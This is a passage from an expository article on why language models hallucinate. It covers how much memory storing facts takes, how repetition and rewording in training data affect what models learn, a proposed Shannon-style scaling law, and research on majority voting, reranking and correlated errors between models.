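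This agrees with the theorem, because the structure accepts one date in 365 for every stranger, and log₂ 365 is about 8.5. But its errors all concern strangers, while the errors in our 10-bit example are spread over everyone. To compare them, suppose a program picks at random among the dates that the memory accepts, and declines to answer if there are none:

| Memory | Bits per fact | Wrong answers about the million people | Strangers who get a date |
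|---|---|---|---|
| One stored date per person | 8.5 | 0% | 100% |
| Independent errors | 10 | 16% | 30% |
| One stored date and a check for strangers | 15.2 | 0% | 1% |

The check in the last row takes about 6.6 bits per person, the same as a filter with a 1% error rate. Much of the memory in a membership test therefore goes towards recognizing which questions the model can answer. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) analyzes how often a model recalls a stored fact wrongly, but it assumes that recognizing which questions the model has seen takes no memory.

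The table also shows that an average over all false claims can be a poor guide to the errors users will see. If they ask only about the million people in the training text, the smallest memory in the table makes no mistakes. One in 365 claims about these people is true, so facts are no longer rare enough for the simple formula. Xu and colleagues also give a version for this case, and its lower bound is zero at 10 bits per fact.

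Training can also change which false claims a model accepts. Guo and Li assume that all false claims are equally likely to come up, but a developer could train a model mostly on mistakes that people might believe. The model could then make more of its errors on claims nobody would ask about.

The model's confidence in these errors also depends on the mixture of claims. If half the claims it judges are facts and it accepts one non-fact in 1,024, the best score for an accepted claim is 99.9%. If the claims instead come evenly from all 365 billion, only about one accepted claim in 356 is true, and the best score is 0.3%. No threshold would separate true claims from false ones in either case, but a user who saw a score of 0.3% would at least have a warning. Xu and colleagues prove that, with a perfectly calibrated score, at least 90% of the claims that score 90% or more are true.

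### From accepting a claim to writing one

A chatbot has to write an answer instead of judging someone else's claim. The theorem still applies because a sentence's probability can serve as its score, as in the Is-It-Valid test. Suppose a model with 10 bits per fact writes birthday sentences without a prompt and gives each of the million true ones the same probability. At least 355 million false sentences must then be at least as probable, so at least 99.7% of the birthday sentences it writes are false.

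A question that names a person leaves 365 possible claims instead of 365 billion, which is why the error rates in the table are so much lower. The same memory can therefore produce very different hallucination rates, depending on what users ask and how the program chooses among the claims the model accepts.

A model that stored just under half of the facts exactly, and gave every other claim a probability of zero, would write no false birthdays. Pretraining discourages this solution because every fact in the training text that the model had not stored would incur an infinite penalty.

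## Does repeating facts in the training data protect them?

The people who prepare training text are the nearest equivalent to the sender in Shannon's diagram, because they can have the true statement before the model stores anything and can repeat it as often as they like. They can include a birthday a thousand times, or word it in a thousand ways. Repetition helps a model store a fact, but it can't enlarge the model's memory. Once the memory is full, protecting some facts means losing others.

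### How many facts fit in 160 bits?

Wang, Xu and Guo calculate this limit in *The Cost of Compression*. They imagine N possible questions, each with one right answer picked at random from K. A learner sees the answers to M of the questions and stores what it can in B bits. It must then answer a question drawn from all N, and its error rate is at least

(M/N) × δ\*(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

The second term covers questions the learner never saw, where it can only guess. The first covers the questions it did see. Here δ\*(r) is the smallest share of wrong answers that a memory of r bits per fact allows, which rate-distortion theory gives as the x that solves

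log₂ K − h(x) − x log₂(K − 1) = r

where h(x) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x. Exact storage takes log₂ K bits per fact. Allowing a share x of errors saves h(x) bits, because the memory doesn't have to record where the errors are. It saves another x log₂(K − 1) bits because the memory doesn't have to record the right answers in those places.

With ten possible answers, exact storage takes 3.32 bits per fact, so 160 bits hold 48 facts. Suppose the learner has seen 96. It could spread its memory over all of them, or store 48 exactly and then either guess or decline to answer the rest:

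| Use of the 160 bits | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over all 96 facts | 71 | 25 | 0 |
| Store 48, guess the rest | 53 | 43 | 0 |
| Store 48, abstain on the rest | 48 | 0 | 48 |

Spreading the memory across all the facts gives about 26% wrong answers, compared with 45% for storing half of them and guessing the rest. The 26% is a theoretical minimum, and a real scheme for only 96 facts would do slightly worse.

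A small example shows how spreading can beat exact storage. Suppose there are seven true-or-false facts and four bits of memory. Storing four facts and guessing the other three gives 1.5 wrong answers on average. But every string of seven bits is at most one flip from a codeword of the (7, 4) Hamming code, and four bits can identify a codeword. Storing the nearest codeword therefore gives at most one wrong answer, and 0.875 on average. However, the stored record doesn't show which answer is wrong. In the larger example, a learner that spreads its memory gets the most answers right but can't tell the 71 right ones from the 25 wrong ones.

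The theorem does not include the memory needed to determine when to abstain. If the 96 facts came from 5,000 possible questions, recording exactly which 96 they were would take about 680 bits, more than four times the memory in the example.

By the data-processing inequality, the answers can't contain more information about the facts than the B bits in memory, however many times the training text repeats those facts. Repetition can still influence which facts are stored, because a fact that appears often contributes more to the average training penalty.

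A learner that can choose what to store does not necessarily do worse when it sees more facts. But if all the facts it sees must share its memory, each one gets fewer bits as their number grows. With 160 bits of memory and 5,000 questions, increasing the number of seen facts from 50 to 2,000 raises the minimum error on those facts from 1% to 79%. The error on all questions falls slightly, from 89% to 86%, because the learner guesses blindly less often. Overall accuracy alone would therefore not show the decline in recall.

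### Teaching random facts to real models

Wang and colleagues tested the idea by teaching language models invented facts, each of which linked a random name to a digit from 0 to 9. They used LoRA, as in the book-number experiments, and varied a setting called rank that controls how many weights are added. Guessing gives 90% errors. Qwen3-8B made these errors on the facts it had been taught:

| Number of facts | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
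|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 2,048 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 8,192 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
| 28,672 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

The pattern fits the theory, since more facts cause more errors and more added weights delay them. But the memory probably wasn't full. Going by the published dimensions of Qwen3-8B, even the rank-4 version has about 3 million added weights, while the answers to all 28,672 questions take up only 95,000 bits. If these weights stored information as well as those in Guo and Li's experiments, they had room for several times that amount. Each fact appeared only 20 times in training (two wordings, ten passes), so too little training may explain the failures better than too little space. Wang and colleagues treat rank as a rough stand-in for memory and don't convert it into bits.

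Another experiment tested whether structure reduces the amount a model must store, by having each invented fact determine the answers to ten questions. With 8,192 questions, the model got 9.1% wrong, compared with 44.7% when every question had an independent answer. The theory predicts an improvement, because the model had only 820 facts to store. With 28,672 questions, the benefit was smaller than the number of facts would suggest. The model had 2,868 facts to store and got 56.3% of the questions wrong, which is worse than the 44.7% it got wrong with 8,192 independent facts.

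The wording of the question mattered too. A version of Qwen-32B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 learned 2,048 facts. Its error rate was 5.2% on direct questions and 19.6% when Wang and colleagues paraphrased them. The model had evidently stored many facts that it could produce only when the wording was familiar.

### Rewording

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied this problem with biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, giving the person's date of birth, city of birth, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained a model on all the biographies, then on questions and answers about half of the people. They then tested it on the same kinds of questions about the other half, whose biographies were in its training data.

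A companion paper, also called *Physics of Language Models* (2023), reports that a model trained on one biography per person, with the sentences always in the same order, answered 9.7% of the questions correctly, even though it could reproduce its training text. A model trained on five biographies per person, with the same facts reworded and the sentences shuffled, answered over 96% correctly.

Allen-Zhu and Li explain the difference by examining the model's internal computations. If a woman's field of study always appears after her birthday, home town and university, the model can learn to produce it from that whole sequence of words. A question that gives only her name doesn't supply the sequence. When the order and wording vary, only her name reliably predicts her field, so the model learns to associate the two.

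Rewording some people's biographies also improved answers about people whose biographies were not reworded. Another remedy was to mix questions about half of the people into the original training text. The model then answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half correctly, even though each person had only one biography.

Copying a sentence exactly therefore has a different effect from rewording it. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that models reproduce a passage word for word more often the more times it was duplicated in the training data. They regard this as a problem, partly because the passage may contain private information. Developers can remove exact duplicates and still keep many different statements of the same fact.

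### Bits per parameter

In a later part of *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much factual knowledge a model can hold. They trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of up to 10 million invented people. They used the probability a model gave to each name and fact to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored.

When every fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored up to about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. The depth and width of the network made little difference. If the facts required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned nearly all of them. When every fact appeared 100 times, the models stored at most about 1 bit per parameter.

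A model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits at the higher rate, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. For a model of that size, the number of times a fact appears could easily be a tighter limit than storage space, because some facts, such as a birthday that is on one web page, appear far fewer than 100 times.

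Current models are far larger than the ones in these experiments and may need fewer repetitions. Carlini and colleagues found that larger models memorize more of their training text.

Estimates of capacity also depend on what researchers count. In *How much can language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues separate what a model has stored about its training data from what it has learned about the process that produced the data. When they eliminated the second kind of learning, GPT-style models held about 3.6 bits per parameter. That figure measures total memorization, while Allen-Zhu and Li counted only names and facts in English text, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict.

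Rewording facts in the training data barely reduces how much knowledge a model can store. A model trained on up to 1,000 different wordings of each biography stored slightly more than a model trained on one wording repeated 1,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the difference to the memory that the second model used for sentence structure. They also had LLaMA2 write 40 versions of each biography. LLaMA2 added irrelevant and sometimes false details, usually different ones in each version, but a model trained on these versions stored only slightly less useful knowledge.

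Other facts in the training text can reduce how much useful knowledge a model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li made seven eighths of the text biographies of people drawn from a pool of 100 million, most of whom appeared once or never. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the model stored as little as one twentieth of the useful knowledge that it stored without the extra text. More repetition recovered most of the loss. The model stored a third as much as it did without the extra text at 300 appearances, and about three quarters as much at 1,000. Extra text that repeated facts about the same 1,000 people did not reduce the useful knowledge stored.

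Marking the useful text reduced the loss without more repetition. When a special token came before every useful biography, the loss at 100 appearances shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, and at 300 appearances it disappeared. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to putting "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia article. Without being told which text was useful, the model could learn that text after the marker contained facts that would come up again.

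### How far training resembles a code

Training on repeated facts resembles an error-correcting code in some ways. Someone who has the original adds redundancy before an unreliable step, and more redundancy leads to fewer errors. There is also a similar capacity limit. The models learned nearly all the facts when these needed less than 1.8 bits per parameter, but they could not store much more than 2 bits per parameter.

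Training can work somewhat like a majority vote. A base model that matches its training text gives each version of a fact a probability close to its share of the mentions. If 90 of 100 web pages give the right birthday and ten have different misprints, the right date gets about 90%, and greedy decoding returns it. As with the repetition code, this depends on the errors being independent and the right version being the most common. If 60 of the pages copied the same wrong date from one source, the model would return that date, and more copies would raise its probability.

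A disk drive that uses the threefold repetition code keeps all three copies, so it can still compare them years later. When a language model is trained on a thousand copies of a birthday, however, each copy adjusts the same weights a little, leaving a compact record of the fact instead of separate copies.

This record can survive some kinds of damage. Developers often quantize a model after training, which means rounding its weights to save space. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded weights from 16 bits to 8 and found almost no loss of knowledge, even in nearly full models. Rounding to 4 bits cut the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. They also report that removing the last layer of a nearly full model could destroy much more than that layer's share of the knowledge, although they left this experiment out of the paper.

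A language model also has no decoder that checks its output. When a disk drive's error-correcting code fails badly, the check bits often reveal the failure. When prompted for a digit, the models that Wang and colleagues overloaded with facts produced one, and a wrong digit looks the same as a right one. Someone who still has the original list of facts can test the model against it and repeat the ones the model gets wrong, but only during training and only for facts on the list.

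### The Shannon Scaling Law

Ouyang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Noisy Channels*, take the comparison with communication further and treat the whole of training as a transmission. Their paper, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, starts from the Shannon–Hartley theorem about channels such as radio links:

capacity = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal power/noise power)

Bandwidth is the range of frequencies available. The channel can carry 1 bit per second for each hertz of bandwidth if the signal is as strong as the noise, and 2 if the signal is three times as strong as the noise.

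Ouyang and colleagues replace bandwidth with the number of parameters, N, and signal power with the number of training tokens, D. Noise has a part that grows with the data, a part that grows with data and model size together, and a constant part. With the exponents renamed, their formula is

capacity = a N^p × log₂(1 + b D^q / (c (DN)^s + d D^t + e))

They take the model's loss (its average penalty on test text) to be 1 divided by this capacity, then choose the nine constants to fit measured losses.

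The formula is meant to explain why more training sometimes makes a model worse. Under standard scaling laws, loss keeps falling as models and training sets grow. But loss measured after the weights are disturbed can fall at first and then rise. Ouyang and colleagues produced this effect by adding random noise to the weights, by rounding them, and by training the model further on mathematics, question answering or code. They used two families of open models, Pythia (160 million to 12 billion parameters) and OLMo2 (1 to 32 billion).

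They compared formulas using R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for one that does no better than always predicting the average. With the heaviest noise, which had a tenth of the power of the weights, their law scored 0.96 on Pythia, compared with 0.83 for the best competing formula and 0.24 for the widely used Chinchilla law. On OLMo2 at the same noise level, two competitors scored very slightly higher than their law.

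Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the law could predict new results, which is harder than fitting old ones. They fitted it to Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and 180 billion training tokens, then used it to predict the losses of the 12-billion-parameter model at up to 307 billion tokens. The law scored 0.85, compared with 0.76 for the best competitor and 0.31 for Chinchilla. When they fitted the formulas to only the first 75 billion tokens of each run, a competing formula predicted the rest better, scoring 0.81 to the law's 0.61.

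These results make the law a useful description of how fragile trained models are, but they are weaker evidence that a model is a channel in Shannon's sense. The Shannon–Hartley theorem starts from assumptions about the noise and derives a limit that no code can beat. Ouyang and colleagues borrow the shape of the formula, but their "capacity" is the inverse of the loss, not a number of bits that anyone could send. They also want the loss to approach zero as capacity grows, but the loss on real text can't fall below the entropy of the text.

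In every fit, the constants imply that the noise from the data grows faster than the signal, even for models left undisturbed after training. Taken literally, this means that any model of fixed size will get worse if training goes on long enough. The undisturbed models in the experiments showed no such decline, so the prediction is an extrapolation.

The law's main limitation for studying hallucination is that it predicts only loss. Ouyang and colleagues measured loss on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, and did not test whether the models answered factual questions correctly. The formula also counts all training tokens alike, so a thousand mentions of one person's birthday and one mention each of a thousand people's birthdays would give the same D, and therefore the same predicted loss.

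## Does sampling many answers and choosing one remove errors?

Once training is over, the closest thing to a repetition code is asking the model the same question several times and choosing one of its answers. This removes errors if the right answer is the most common one, or if the program that chooses can recognize the right answer. Otherwise, more samples can make a wrong answer more likely to be chosen.

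### Voting and reranking

In majority voting, also called self-consistency, a program samples N answers and returns the most common one, even if fewer than half of the answers agree on it. A reranker instead scores the answers, for example with tests or a second model trained to judge quality.

Farinhas and colleagues count voting as a kind of reranking, since the number of matching answers is also a score. But a vote uses only how often the model gives each answer, while other scores can use evidence about whether the answer is right. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) points out that voting and other reranking methods also benefit from different samples. More varied answers help a good reranker, which needs only one right candidate, but they can hurt a vote because the right answer may no longer be the most common one.

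### Failure rates for independent candidates

A perfect reranker chooses an acceptable answer whenever there is one among the candidates. If each of N candidates is independently unacceptable with probability ε, a perfect reranker fails with probability εᴺ. A reranker that chooses at random fails with probability ε, however many candidates there are. With five candidates and an ε of 0.3, the perfect reranker fails 0.24% of the time and the random one fails 30% of the time.

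Real rerankers are somewhere in between. Farinhas and colleagues describe them with the Mallows model, a standard probability distribution over rankings. In this model, the candidates have a true ranking from best to worst, with every acceptable answer above every unacceptable one. The reranker's chance of choosing a candidate falls by a constant factor, e^(−λ), with each step down this ranking. If the factor is 0.5 and there are five candidates, the chances are 51.6%, 25.8%, 12.9%, 6.5% and 3.2%.

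Write x for this factor. If K of the N candidates are unacceptable, they take the last K places in the true ranking, and the reranker picks one of them with probability (x^(N−K) − x^N)/(1 − x^N). To get the overall failure rate, we average over K. Each acceptable candidate contributes a factor of x to x^(N−K) and each unacceptable one a factor of 1, so the average of x^(N−K) is [x(1 − ε) + ε]^N. This gives

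failure rate = ([x(1 − ε) + ε]^N − x^N)/(1 − x^N)

For ε = 0.3, N = 5 and x = 0.5, the failure rate is (0.65⁵ − 0.5⁵)/(1 − 0.5⁵), or about 8.8%. With many candidates, each extra one multiplies the failure rate by about 0.65, compared with 0.3 for the perfect reranker. The failure rate still falls exponentially, at about the rate a perfect reranker would achieve with a model that was wrong 65% of the time.

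However, a reranker that does better than random may not bring the error down to zero. Farinhas and colleagues give the example of a reranker whose chance of choosing a candidate falls in equal steps from the best to the worst, so that with five candidates the chances are in the ratio 5:4:3:2:1. As the number of candidates grows, the chance that it chooses one of the worst 30% approaches 0.3², or 9%. In general, if a fraction ε of the candidates are wrong, this reranker's error approaches ε².

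| Candidates | Perfect reranker | Mallows, factor 0.5 | Equal steps | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 8.8% | 16% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.2% | 13% | 30% |
| 20 | almost 0 | 0.02% | 11% | 30% |
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 9% | 30% |

With a factor of 0.5, the Mallows model requires the reranker to pick the single best answer at least half of the time, even from a million candidates. Farinhas and colleagues prove that error also approaches zero as the number of candidates grows for a weaker type of reranker, described by the Zipf–Mandelbrot model, but more slowly. They acknowledge that there is no simple way to tell whether either model describes a particular reranker.

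### Hard questions slow the improvement

These formulas assume that ε is the same for every question. Suppose instead that a model fails 10% of the time on half of the questions and 90% of the time on the other half. Its average failure rate is 50%, so εᴺ gives a failure rate of 0.1% with ten candidates. But all ten candidates fail on 35% of the hard questions, so even a perfect reranker fails on about 17% of all questions.

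Farinhas and colleagues allow for this by treating the failure probability as random, with a Beta distribution that has two parameters, α and β. The failure rate of a perfect reranker is then

α/(α + β) × (α + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (α + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1)

which falls in proportion to N^(−β) when N is large. This is a power law, and much slower than an exponential. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, derive the same law from differences in difficulty between questions. The rate still tends to zero, provided there is no group of questions that the model never answers acceptably.

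### Tests on programs and medical translation

Farinhas and colleagues tested their laws on 400 short Python problems, fitting the parameters on half and checking the fit on the other half. DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote 200 programs for each problem. The researchers ran the programs on one test case, discarded those that crashed, and took a majority vote on the results.

For a perfect reranker, the researchers estimated α at 0.1 and β at 0.309. With these values, the formula gives a failure rate of 24% for one program, 14% for five, 11% for ten and 4.4% for 200. Halving the rate takes about nine times as many programs. If failures were independent, five programs would bring the rate below 0.1%. The researchers call this fit imperfect, though their curve for majority voting matched the data well.

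In their other test, TowerInstruct 13B translated English sentences about COVID-19 into Portuguese, Spanish and Russian, producing 50 candidates per sentence. The fitted formula for a perfect reranker gives a failure rate of 18% with one candidate and about 2.8% with 50. The researchers also compared two real rerankers. One works like a vote, picking the translation most similar on average to the other candidates. The other uses a model that estimates quality from the original sentence and the translation. The vote-like method failed less often, but it had an advantage because it measured similarity with COMET-22, the same automatic score used to judge which translations were acceptable.

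### What a perfect reranker has to know

Suppose a model knows nothing about Kalai's birthday and picks dates at random, so ε is 364/365. If it produces 1,000 dates, there is a 94% chance that the right one is among them, and a perfect reranker would return it. But a reranker that could pick the right date from this list could also pick it from a calendar. The samples contain no information about the birthday, so the reranker must supply all 8.5 bits needed to identify one date out of 365.

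Reranking is more useful when checking an answer is easier than finding one. Tests can reject a faulty program, and a proof checker can reject a faulty proof, even if neither can produce a correct one. These checks provide evidence from outside the model.

A reranker also can't choose a right answer that the model didn't produce. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) describes an experiment in which three models each answered 150 questions 16 times. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 answers was right 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 only 43% of the time, so even a perfect reranker would have left more than half of these errors uncorrected.

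### Votes settle on the most frequent answer

A majority vote can be taken without knowing the right answer, but this also limits its accuracy. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability under the model. The vote therefore converges on the model's most probable answer, whether or not that answer is right. Bay and Yearick call the share of questions on which the most probable answer is right the "modal ceiling", and adding votes cannot raise accuracy permanently above it.

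Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. The remaining 30% is spread so thinly over other wrong answers that no two samples share one. With ties broken at random, the results are:

| Votes | Right answer wins | Common wrong answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 40% |
| 5 | 36% | 57% |
| 25 | 27% | 73% |
| 101 | 11% | 89% |

Taking a vote among a few samples helps slightly because it eliminates most of the scattered answers. As the number of samples grows further, the right answer's chance of winning falls towards zero. If the common wrong answer were scattered like the others, the right answer would win nearly every large vote with only 30% support. The right answer needs more than half the votes when there are only two options, as in the repetition code, but with many possible answers it only needs more votes than each of the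 others.

Voting converges faster when the most probable answer has a larger lead. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that K votes return the most probable answer with probability at least 1 − (A − 1)e^(−Kγ²/2), where A is the number of possible answers and γ is the lead over the runner-up. For a question with 365 possible answers, this guarantees a 99% chance of returning the most probable answer after about 2,100 votes if the lead is 10 percentage points, and after about 85 if it is 50 points. The bound is conservative, so fewer votes are often enough.

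Bay and Yearick measured the ceiling using answers that other researchers had published. They had 10,000 samples for each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 256 for each problem in MATH-500, a harder set.

| Model and test | Single answer right | Vote right | Right answer in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 93% | 97% | 100% |
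| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | 27% | 45% | 88% |

Voting improved all three results, but on MATH-500 it stopped helping much after about 64 samples. Only 20% of the MATH-500 problems had more than half of their sampled answers right. Voting solved more than 20% of the problems because the wrong answers often differed from one another, so the right answer could win with less than half the votes. These models are small or old by current standards, and voting with a stronger model would level off at a higher accuracy.

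The wrong votes come from the model's distribution of answers, not from one sample influencing another. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions on the MATH-500 problems and found that the model's success rate on a given problem hardly varied between them, so the draws were effectively independent. But they all came from the same distribution, and if its most probable answer is wrong, drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to choose that answer.

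### Averages and unanimity can mislead

*When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) explains that, for questions with two possible answers, whether voting helps across a whole test depends on how the errors are distributed over the questions. If a model is right 75% of the time on each question, a majority vote over very many answers will be right on every question. If the model is always right on 55% of the questions and right 45% of the time on the rest, a single answer is still right about 75% of the time. But the vote is right on only 55% of the questions, because it is wrong wherever the model is slightly worse than chance.

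*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) says voting backfires on a question when a vote among 64 answers has lower expected accuracy than a single answer. Althoubi reports that this happened on 56.6% of the hard science questions in GPQA-Diamond for one small model and 65.7% for another. These figures count a fall from 5% to 0% the same as a fall from 45% to 0%, so they don't show how much voting lowered accuracy overall.

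Unanimous votes can be wrong too. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), all eight candidate answers agreed on 55% to 59% of the questions in three medical tests, and between 13.4% and 22.3% of these unanimous answers were wrong. Unanimity was even less reliable on a harder set of expert-level questions, where all the candidates agreed 29% of the time and 79% of those answers were wrong.

Althoubi tried seven ways of giving more weight to answers in which the model seems confident. He used each with eight models on five tests, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote after he corrected for the number of comparisons. The weighted votes chose the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time and were right in 56.3% of the remaining cases.

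### Do different models make different mistakes?

If one model's most probable answer is wrong, answers from another company's model might outvote it. This works only if the models tend to make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For the 71 models on HELM, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong options at random. For the 349 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, it was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% at random.

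Pairs of models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on more errors. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain seem harder to correct by a vote among good models.

The same problem affects a reranker that uses a model as a judge. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. This overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because a wrong answer was marked right whenever the judge had made the same mistake.

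Some of this agreement may come from the questions. A multiple-choice question often includes one tempting wrong option, and *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that raw agreement depends on how strongly such options attract models in general. The paper also measures how often two models are wrong in the same way, as a share of the pairs of answers in which at least one is wrong. Among four example pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond, this share ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%. Choosing models that make different errors may therefore matter more than adding models.

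Shared errors also limit the benefit of averaging forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimated probabilities for 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly aligned. A standard formula from survey statistics, which Bay and Yearick also use, converts n correlated estimates into an equivalent number of independent ones:

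effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation. Three forecasts with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Correlations among human forecasters are typically between 0.1 and 0.3, and at 0.2 three people would be worth about 2.1. The human figures come from earlier research, so the questions may not have been equally surprising. Any unexpected event pushes all forecasters' errors in the same direction.

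Some evidence also favours mixing models. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that a vote among independently trained models can outperform process reward models, which are trained to grade the steps of a solution, and identifies less correlated errors as the decisive reason. This is compatible with the other results, because some combinations of models can still be useful even when the average correlation between models' errors is well above zero.

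### Voting on mathematics and on facts

In mathematics, voting can combine the probabilities of different chains of reasoning that reach the same answer, an advantage it mostly lacks for simple facts. Suppose a model can reach the right answer to a problem by four chains of reasoning, each with a probability of 8%, and a wrong answer by one chain with a probability of 20%. The most probable single text is wrong, but the right answer has a total probability of 32%, so it can win a vote that counts only final answers.

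A question about a birthday doesn't involve such chains of reasoning. If the model writes the date directly, the most common date among the samples will usually be the one greedy decoding would have produced, and voting takes many times as much computation.

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether polling makes answers more truthful when there is no convenient way to check them. On five benchmarks, polling gave no consistent gain in accuracy over a single sample, even with 25 times the computation. The paper contrasts this with mathematics and programming, where an external check can filter out wrong candidates. This contrast compares voting with reranking, so it doesn't by itself show that voting works better in mathematics.

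*Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) allows a closer comparison because it applies plain voting to both kinds of question. Increasing the number of answers from 5 to 20 had these effects:

| Test | Right with 5 answers | Right with 20 answers | Fall in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 86.3% | 89.6% | 24% |
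| MATH (competition mathematics) | 32.8% | 38.3% | 8% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 70.9% | 73.1% | 8% |

Voting therefore helps with some factual questions. A model that has learned a fact imperfectly may still give the right answer more often than any other, and a vote then recovers it. Voting removed at least as large a share of the errors in trivia as in competition mathematics. The table doesn't include the gain from the first few votes, which could be larger and could differ between subjects.

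### Voting on programs

Two correct programs rarely have identical code, so votes can't be counted by comparing text. Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, instead compare what the programs do. Their method, functional majority voting, runs all candidates on the same test inputs and doesn't need the correct outputs. It discards any program that crashes or runs out of time. Each remaining program gets a point whenever its output for an input matches another program's, and the program with the most points wins. Two programs that disagree only on one unusual input can still earn points from each other on the rest.

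They tested this on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, with 64 candidates per problem. A single program from Qwen3-4B-Instruct was right 30.8% of the time, and the vote raised this to 41.2%. At least one of the 64 was right on 48.9% of the problems, so voting achieved a little over half of the improvement possible with a perfect reranker. The benchmark supplied the test inputs, but a user might have to ask a model to invent them.

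Launer and colleagues then trained the model to produce programs that agreed with the vote. A single program from the trained model was correct up to 36.9% of the time, but the share of problems with at least one correct program in 64 fell to 45.0%, and the vote became slightly less accurate. The training seems to have taught the model to reproduce its common answers more reliably without teaching it to solve new problems. The researchers attribute the lack of further progress to substantial agreement on wrong programs, which the training also rewarded.

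In *ExeCRE*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to identify programs that make the same mistakes. Their method runs several candidates on about 1,000 random inputs and records whether each output matches the majority. A statistical model called Dawid–Skene then estimates each program's reliability from its pattern of agreement across all the inputs. The method gives more weight to programs it estimates to be more reliable, so it can choose a minority's output when several unreliable programs make the same mistake.

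Dong and colleagues used the most reliable program to check other code and decide whether it needed repair. With GPT-5.2 on 182 LiveCodeBench problems, an existing method gave misleading feedback on correct code in an average of 113.2 cases, compared with 14.0 for theirs. But the Dawid–Skene model assumes that programs err independently once the type of input is known. If most candidates are based on the same misunderstanding and give the same wrong output on every input, agreement alone can't reveal that the majority is wrong.

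### Changing the problem to separate the errors

A model that consistently misunderstands a problem will probably repeat its mistake if the user only rewords the question. Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, instead ask the model to solve a different problem whose answer determines what the original answer should be. For example, a program that reads a file format has to undo the work of a program that writes it, but the two use different algorithms. A model may get both wrong, but its mistakes are less likely to match exactly.

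In semantic triangulation, every solution to the original problem, right or wrong, must correspond to exactly one solution to the transformed problem, ignoring differences in code that don't affect behaviour. Right solutions to one problem must correspond to right solutions to the other. A wrong program can then pass the check only if the model makes the corresponding mistake on the transformed problem.

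One test problem gives a program a string with some letters replaced by question marks, and a shorter target string. The program has to fill in the question marks so that the target's letters appear in the right order. For "a?a" and the target "ab", it should return "aba". GPT-4o solved the problem 7% of the time but made its most common error 23% of the time, so a vote over many samples would choose that error.

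We can see from these numbers why triangulation might help. Two independent solutions to the original problem are both right with probability 0.07², or 0.5%, and both contain the common error with probability 0.23², or 5.3%, so they are about eleven times as likely to agree on the error as on the right answer. Now suppose the model also solves the transformed problem 7% of the time, but makes the corresponding mistake only 1% of the time (an invented figure). The solutions to the two problems then match on the right answer 0.5% of the time, as before, but on the common error only 0.23% of the time. Ignoring rarer errors, about two thirds of the matches are right.

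For the string problem, Dai and colleagues' tool generates two transformed problems. The first is to list every valid way to fill in the question marks for a given target. The second is to list every target that a given filled-in string satisfies. If a program for the first problem lists "ab" as a way to fill in "??" for the target "a", a program for the second should list "a" among the targets for "ab". The tool looks for programs that agree in this way, then accepts or rejects solutions to the original problem by checking them against the trusted list of valid strings. This also helps when a problem has several right answers, which can split an ordinary vote.

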